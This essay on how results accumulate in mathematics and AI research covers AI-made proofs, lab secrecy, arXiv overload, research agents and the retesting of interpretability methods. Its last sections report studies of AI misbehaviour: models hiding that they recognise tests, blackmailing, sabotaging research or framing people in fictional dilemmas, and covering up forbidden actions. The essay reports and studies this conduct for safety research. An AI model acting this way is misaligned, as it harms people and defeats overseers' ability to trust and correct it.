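A checked proof can last without anyone understanding it. This became a pressing concern in 2026, when AI systems began to solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed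 and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than people can discuss and simplify the ideas in them, and that ideas nobody takes up will never become part of mathematics.

Hardly anyone needs Fermat's Last Theorem itself, but mathematicians have used the methods in Andrew Wiles's proof to settle many other questions. If Wiles had left only a computer file and a verdict that the proof was correct, mathematicians would have gained the theorem but not the methods, which are most of the proof's value.

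Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. He does accept that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's theorem by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 6, 12 and 18, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again in his studies.

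Gowers's own research is also an example of Sutton's bitter lesson. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it, and language models have now succeeded without the group's insights. He still thinks the work is worth doing for the understanding it gives.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) is more critical. Timothy Nguyen, who wrote about the role of rigor in AI, says that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so machine-made proofs just add to their tools. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for how many papers they publish. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly says that the economics of the field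 led people to confuse the product with its by-product long before AI models existed.

Nguyen is right that a theorem is safe to build on even if nobody has understood its proof, because its statement specifies what holds and under what conditions. The argument doesn't carry over well to neural networks. A trained network also works without anyone understanding it, but it comes with no statement of the conditions under which it will keep working.

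The table compares the four fields on the five tests for a foundation.

| Test | Physics | Mathematics | Psychology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives retesting | Mostly, though measurements often differ by more than their stated errors | Nearly always, and computers can recheck formal proofs | Often not | Large gains usually, small ones often not |
| Combines with other results | Yes, through shared theory and instruments | Yes, wherever the conditions hold | Seldom, according to Newell | In shared programs yes, across separate papers often not |
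| Predicts new cases | Often to several decimal places | With certainty, within the stated conditions | Usually only a direction | Loss fairly well, most other things poorly |
| Outlasts a change of method | Measurements and equations mostly do | Yes | Phenomena do better than explanations | Some techniques do, explanations seldom |
| Remains accessible | Textbooks and reviewed data tables | Textbooks and Mathlib | Papers, but details get lost between them | Good for shared code, poor for private models |

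## Whether later researchers can find and use earlier results

Private models do poorly on access, the last of the five tests, but they used to do better. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design, the number of training tokens and the mix of text they came from. Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had published their scaling laws a few months earlier. Because this information was public, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind could find the error in the scaling laws and publish a correction in 2022.

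In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes leading developers as increasingly reluctant to publish their algorithmic advances, which then spread only through leaks or when someone else makes the same discovery. Since then, the leading American companies have mostly published long reports on their models' test results and risks, with little about how they trained them.

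When a lab keeps its methods secret, other researchers have to redo its work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek had to spend time and compute working out its own method, which it published with R1 four months later.

### How much of the lead is secret

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what companies' private methods are worth. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this formula:

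ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

Under this formula, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term measures progress that all developers share. The company term measures how much better one developer's models do than expected from their compute and date, and the model term is the remainder. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For example, the period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress raised scores as much as using about 7.5 times the compute would.

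Compared with small developers, company effects were equivalent to having between 2.3 times the compute, for DeepSeek, and about 60 times, for Microsoft and Nvidia. These effects mattered much less at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, to 85% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company could keep a lead for long through private methods alone. If so, outsiders mainly lack money for compute, rather than knowledge of those methods.

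That conclusion depends on numbers that the companies keep secret. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outsider's estimate. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 scored far below what the formula predicts. Relative to Llama 2, the shortfall is equivalent to losing 98% of its compute. An estimate that was much too high would produce this pattern and exaggerate the importance of compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute dominated, but they had to leave out large private models. The company effect for OpenAI is also very uncertain. The study's best guess is that it equals about 10 times the compute, but the margin of error runs from roughly a fifth to more than 500 times.

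A large company effect doesn't have to come from a secret, either. The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting parts out of a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original, and it published the method. The study counts only the compute for the small model, so some of the "secret sauce" it measures comes from building on earlier work.

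Companies don't seem to have a reliable private method for training efficient models. Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Some of this variation exists because the models were built for different purposes, but a company that fully understood its own successes would probably repeat them more consistently.

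### Building on open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, so other developers can train it further. In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small models for mathematics. DeepSeek trained the version with 1.5 billion parameters on about 800,000 answers, most of them worked solutions from its own much larger reasoning model. The result was R1-Distill, the starting point for several of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested. In February 2025, five months after Alibaba's release, a group at Berkeley trained R1-Distill further with a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had published, and released the result as DeepScaleR. The computing for this last step cost about $4,500, and the gain persisted in the retest.

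Such chains are common. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of the models on one public leaderboard to 211 base models.

Open weights are less useful for finding out why a model works. Alibaba did not release Qwen's training text, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it included some of the test questions researchers later used to measure improvements. Only a few developers also publish their models' training data, code and intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo.

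Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. They argue that whether the gap between open and private models will close depends on how people measure it. Suppose a private model answers 99% of questions correctly and an open one 90%, and some years later the figures are 99.9% and 99%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 9 points to 0.9, but the private model still makes a tenth as many errors as the open one, so it can work about ten times as long before making one.

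Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum if the weaker developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. They assume that everyone benefits from the same algorithmic progress. Secrecy breaks that assumption, which would delay the convergence but not prevent it. The delay matters to researchers because some methods only show their value at a large scale, and outsiders may be unable to discover those methods for themselves until their budgets catch up.

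### Forty thousand papers a month

Publishing a result doesn't help if nobody can find it. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where most AI researchers post their papers, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. In response, arXiv is limiting each person to two submissions per month from October 1, as Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. There used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so few people submitted unusually often, and volunteer moderators reined them in. AI tools have raised that limit, and September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

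AI research is growing fastest. According to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, submissions to arXiv's main AI category rose more than sixfold in the same two years, or doubled about every nine months. arXiv complains of thin papers with a very narrow scope and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several papers. A rejected paper also counts toward the monthly submission limit, so authors have a reason to report the whole study in one paper.

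The cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 in October. The limit applies only to the author who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. The October figure also suggests that most papers come from people who stay within the limit anyway. In a blog post, Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers have, when researchers using AI can now get from one question to the next in days. That description of the cap is fair, but readers also have limited time.

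Hamming proposed careful survey articles as the remedy for too many papers. Surveys have become hard to trust because AI makes them easy to produce. In late 2025, arXiv began requiring outside peer review for computer science review articles and position papers, after what The Decoder describes as a flood of AI-generated reviews.

Some papers also cite work that doesn't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. That is only about 1% of the papers, but all of them had passed peer review, and readers can't use an invented reference to check a claim. A few months later arXiv said it would ban authors who submit papers with such errors. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the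 main aim was to stop careless or dishonest people from trying repeatedly. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the ban on so many papers.

### Correcting mistakes

Most AI research appears at conferences, which have no standing editor to correct papers afterwards. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest machine learning conferences can't force authors to withdraw a faulty paper and have no way to attach a correction to it. Reviewers have only a few weeks to find mistakes, and submissions to NeurIPS have grown tenfold in less than ten years.

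One of their examples concerns a formula that many later studies used. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the best. OpenAI researchers gave an exact formula in 2020 for how far this moves the output away from the original model's usual behavior:

distance = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers, the formula gives 1.84, but this is only an upper limit on the true distance. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 16 changes nothing, and the true distance is zero. Other researchers had used the formula to study what happens when a model is pushed too hard toward a high score. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correction changes those results.

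Corrections are also hard to find. *Doc2Vec*, a 2014 paper on representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. A reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Another researcher found that the baseline for a new optimizer had been badly tuned but posted this only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a paper about it.

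Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge criticism as carefully as new work and the criticized authors could reply. They chose the name over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading story. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Some of them also wrote several of the refutations they use as examples, so they would benefit from such a track. But it is easy to confirm that the papers they name have no corrections attached.

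NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track but did not create a refutations track. The closest thing so far is a trial described in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which had run separately for years, is now an official track of the December 2026 conference and welcomes failed replications as well as successful ones.

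The track covers only part of what Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. A study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it doesn't appear in the conference's proceedings. It must also concern work published since 2025, which rules out both *Doc2Vec* and the 2020 formula. Correcting old papers with many citations would probably help the most people.

### Agents that repeat and extend earlier work

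AI agents could relieve some of these problems, because they can read and rerun far more papers than people can. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun. They gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

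If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent scores 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20% over the 19 tasks. When the improvement was described in ordinary language, in pseudocode and in a short paper, the best agent reached about 46%. More information didn't always help. One record depended on a software tool that was probably too new for the models to know, and adding the tool's documentation slightly lowered their scores.

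In the test closest to cumulative research, the best agent had to build each improvement on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code instead, it recovered about 60% of the second as well, because it was no longer building on its own accumulated errors.

Those models date from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. In Prime Intellect's later contest, the best agent closed most of the gap to the human record, though on a different track and with far more time.

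*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks, which include choosing training text and making a model resist hostile prompts, each allow 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work through the same coding agent, and they compared models with the best human attempt on each task. A model that reaches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2.

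Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result.

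To see how agents use earlier research, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the agents' chosen solutions. The less efficient runs mostly tuned a known recipe. At multipliers of about 0.5 and above, most solutions combined several published methods in a new way. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' solutions, 72% of which were also combinations, so this doesn't suggest that the agents are less original. Both relied on published methods, so secrecy would hold back automated research as well as human research.

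Choosing which problems to work on seems harder for models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. The comparison measures how well models predict what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody tried would count against them. Researchers don't fully agree on what is worth trying. Anthropic built a test from the choices AI safety researchers made within 92 pairs of proposed experiments, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

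### What agents leave for people to use

An agent's result is useful to other researchers only if they can tell how much to trust it. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Agents that work this way could fill the literature with small gains that disappear on retesting, much faster than people did.

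Jaffe and Sherburn's setup at least produces a readable record, because the model has to describe each experiment in words and the coding agent has to write a report. But when they let Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, it performed about as well for roughly half the cost in model usage, so a company that cares only about the score has little reason to pay for the written exchange. Jaffe and Sherburn also withhold the tasks to keep them out of future training data, which leaves most of what the agents learned unavailable to other researchers, who can't check the solutions or build on them.

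Agents can produce better records when instructed to. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result, and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Later researchers can learn from a failed prediction, but a list of settings that scored well gives them no reason to expect those settings to work elsewhere.

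## Interpretability and alignment research as a test case

Knowing why a result holds matters most in AI safety, because a model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave in a situation nobody tested. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained models, and alignment researchers try to make models behave as intended. Both areas are young, so a reader can trace an idea from its first success to its retests.

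### More features than neurons

In the late 2010s, researchers studying image networks hoped that each neuron would detect one recognizable thing. Many did, but one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each feature, such as the presence of a car, corresponds to a pattern across several neurons.

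Two neurons are enough to store three features if they have these patterns:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect A, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by A's pattern and adds the products. The total is 1 when A is present alone and −0.5 when B or C is. Networks usually replace negative totals with zero, which removes the −0.5. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, because when A and B are both present, each registers at only half strength. In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed that tiny networks learn such arrangements when their features are rare enough.

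If large networks do the same, anyone who looks at single neurons will see mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. Let x be the list of numbers that one layer of a language model produces for one token. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to f_m, most of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of x, called x̂, by adding up one pattern for each active feature. Training minimizes

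loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty on active features, scaled by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every active feature has a strength of 1. The loss is 9 with 50 active features and an error of 4, but 8 with 20 active features and an error of 6, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the shorter description. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly with features that mean nothing. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

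In autumn 2023, two groups reported that this method found understandable features in small language models. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The next month, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind soon released hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

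Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a model running on an autoencoder's reconstruction usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's compute. Most papers reported the change in loss, which made this easy to miss because, with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by only about 12%.

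### Retests against simpler methods

By 2025, researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders without knowing whether the features they found were the ones models use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if the method worked, it should help with some task people already cared about. They chose detecting harmful user requests, including those that use a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals).

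The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers in machine learning. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a detector built on a few autoencoder features to do better on the new examples because it had less room to learn accidental patterns.

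Instead, the linear probe did better on the new data, where it still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new data, and training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original numbers, so the autoencoders were losing relevant information.

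Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they chose the best method using one part of the data and scored it on another, both with and without autoencoders among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder for 14 datasets, and including autoencoders slightly lowered the average score. Autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage when data was scarce, when one answer was much more common, or when many labels were wrong.

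Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on one biology dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. Detectors that used autoencoder features from only the last token beat simpler methods on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the detectors could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but the simpler methods were still limited to the last token. Once the simpler methods could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that they had wanted autoencoders to win but were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared against a strong baseline.

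A feature can fail on new cases. In one example, a feature that researchers had labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the texts people had looked at, but it was broader than what the feature detected.

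Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight versions of the autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers had mostly judged each version by how well it rebuilt x with a given number of active features. Newer versions did slightly better on the detection tasks on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with document search before 2009, a series of published improvements had produced very little progress on the task that mattered.

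Autoencoders did help find faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless requests very well. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have learned to look for questions instead of harm. They removed such differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a similar fault in a dataset where text by ChatGPT usually ended in a period and human text often didn't. They could then also find it with a simple classifier, so autoencoders may be convenient for this work but not necessary.

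These tests show that current autoencoders are poor detectors, but not that their features are meaningless. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. For example, the model may not use "harmful intent" as a concept. A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by building artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

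### What later work kept

Google DeepMind's team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. Other researchers kept the objective of rebuilding a language model's activations but dropped the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

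The objective still does not reward descriptions for being true, so the old weakness could return in a form that is easier to believe. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than the baselines. One of the paper's lead authors had led the 2025 retest, and the new work includes the kind of comparison recommended in the retest.

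In a smaller line of work, researchers combined results within months. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes there affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in texts. Some positions are very noisy and distort the average. Another project, the R-lens, improved how the effects are calculated. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a third version that keeps this improvement and learns to ignore most of the noisy positions. It has the same form as the original, so users can swap it in, and the code is public. Anthropic presents the update as preliminary.

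Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes much further and rejects the reason for building autoencoders. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the 2019 example that introduced superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example that fits the pattern.

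Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in that image network mostly to architectural flaws and weak tools. With later architectural improvements and the same training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a preliminary audit suggests that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting their positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had estimated that about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable.

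A change that large needs independent retesting, especially since the figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He treats this as reasonable growth, but a stricter judge might count several jobs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes related evidence from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one kind of model raises the loss by only 2.9%. By the rough conversion used above, that is like losing more than 40% of the training compute, so the weak activity is not just noise. The toy networks of 2022 are also still evidence that superposition can happen, whether or not it happens in large models.

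### A full account or useful tools

The dispute over neurons matters most to researchers who want a full account of how models work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is hard to accept given the example of the Cornish steam engineers. But he has a good reason to want the full scan, because a linear probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for and can illustrate with examples. A developer worried about a kind of deception that nobody has imagined needs a method that can find things nobody was looking for. Simon and colleagues hope that their theory of training will support this work.

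Google DeepMind's team gave up this goal in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress by experiment. One reason is that nobody knows whether models contain a single true set of concepts to find. Smith and colleagues had already argued that a decent approximation may be enough to tell whether a model is pretending to be aligned.

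The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behavior might not have carried over to real use. Researchers there changed the model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and watched how it behaved. This didn't require a full account of the model.

Practical tasks can mislead too. A method may succeed for a reason its inventors didn't expect, or fail because the task was a bad choice, as Smith and colleagues say of their own experiment. Still, scoring a method objectively against a strong baseline took only months to reveal a problem that better reconstructions had hidden for more than a year.

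Anthropic's interpretability team also moved toward near-term uses during 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published that December, that the team's main agenda had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. The team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may soon reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons don't refute the case for understanding models fully, but one of the main supporters of that goal no longer puts it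 first.

### Which alignment training carries over

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of training avoid this problem, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

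| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. They differed from the test because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

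Kutasov and colleagues then checked the models with a broader automated audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on the dilemmas themselves improved scores on those dilemmas but not on the audit. This is risky because developers lose a warning sign while most of the problem remains. For example, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

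In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the methods' effects add to one another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. They released their code, which makes their work easier to extend. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's own models and training systems, and they warn that other companies may get different results.

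Kutasov's results are compatible with Lindsey's judgment, because one kind of training can carry over much better than another and still not carry over far enough. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that they don't fully understand why the methods work. Without that understanding, it is hard to predict where the good behavior will stop.

### Do these areas have a paradigm?

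Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it lacks the kind of shared achievement Kuhn described. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said so in a 2021 guide for newcomers. People who hold this view usually conclude that newcomers should work out for themselves what the problem is, and that funders should support many approaches until one clearly succeeds.

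The description fits interpretability less well than alignment. After 2023, researchers who worked on autoencoders shared an example to follow, a set of puzzles and a way of scoring solutions, which is close to Kuhn's normal science. Their mistake was to trust a score that didn't measure what they wanted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, sets out what remains unsolved, so the field agrees on many of its questions. Sharkey later argued that interpretability has a paradigm, largely inherited from neuroscience, and that the trouble with autoencoders is a crisis within it.

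Part of alignment research now looks like normal science as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature and devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But all ten failures already had public tests.

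Researchers have no such test for models too capable for people to check, and they disagree about how much success with current models shows about those. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Supporting many approaches to aligning future models makes sense, since nobody can yet tell which one is working.

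Cammarata instead concludes that interpretability should pursue "rapid normal science" on the neurons themselves, with agents running experiments on a large scale. Work on autoencoders was also rapid, with eight versions in less than fifteen months, but researchers learned how little these had improved at detecting concepts only when somebody compared them with ordinary classifiers. The neuron program would therefore need such comparisons from the start.
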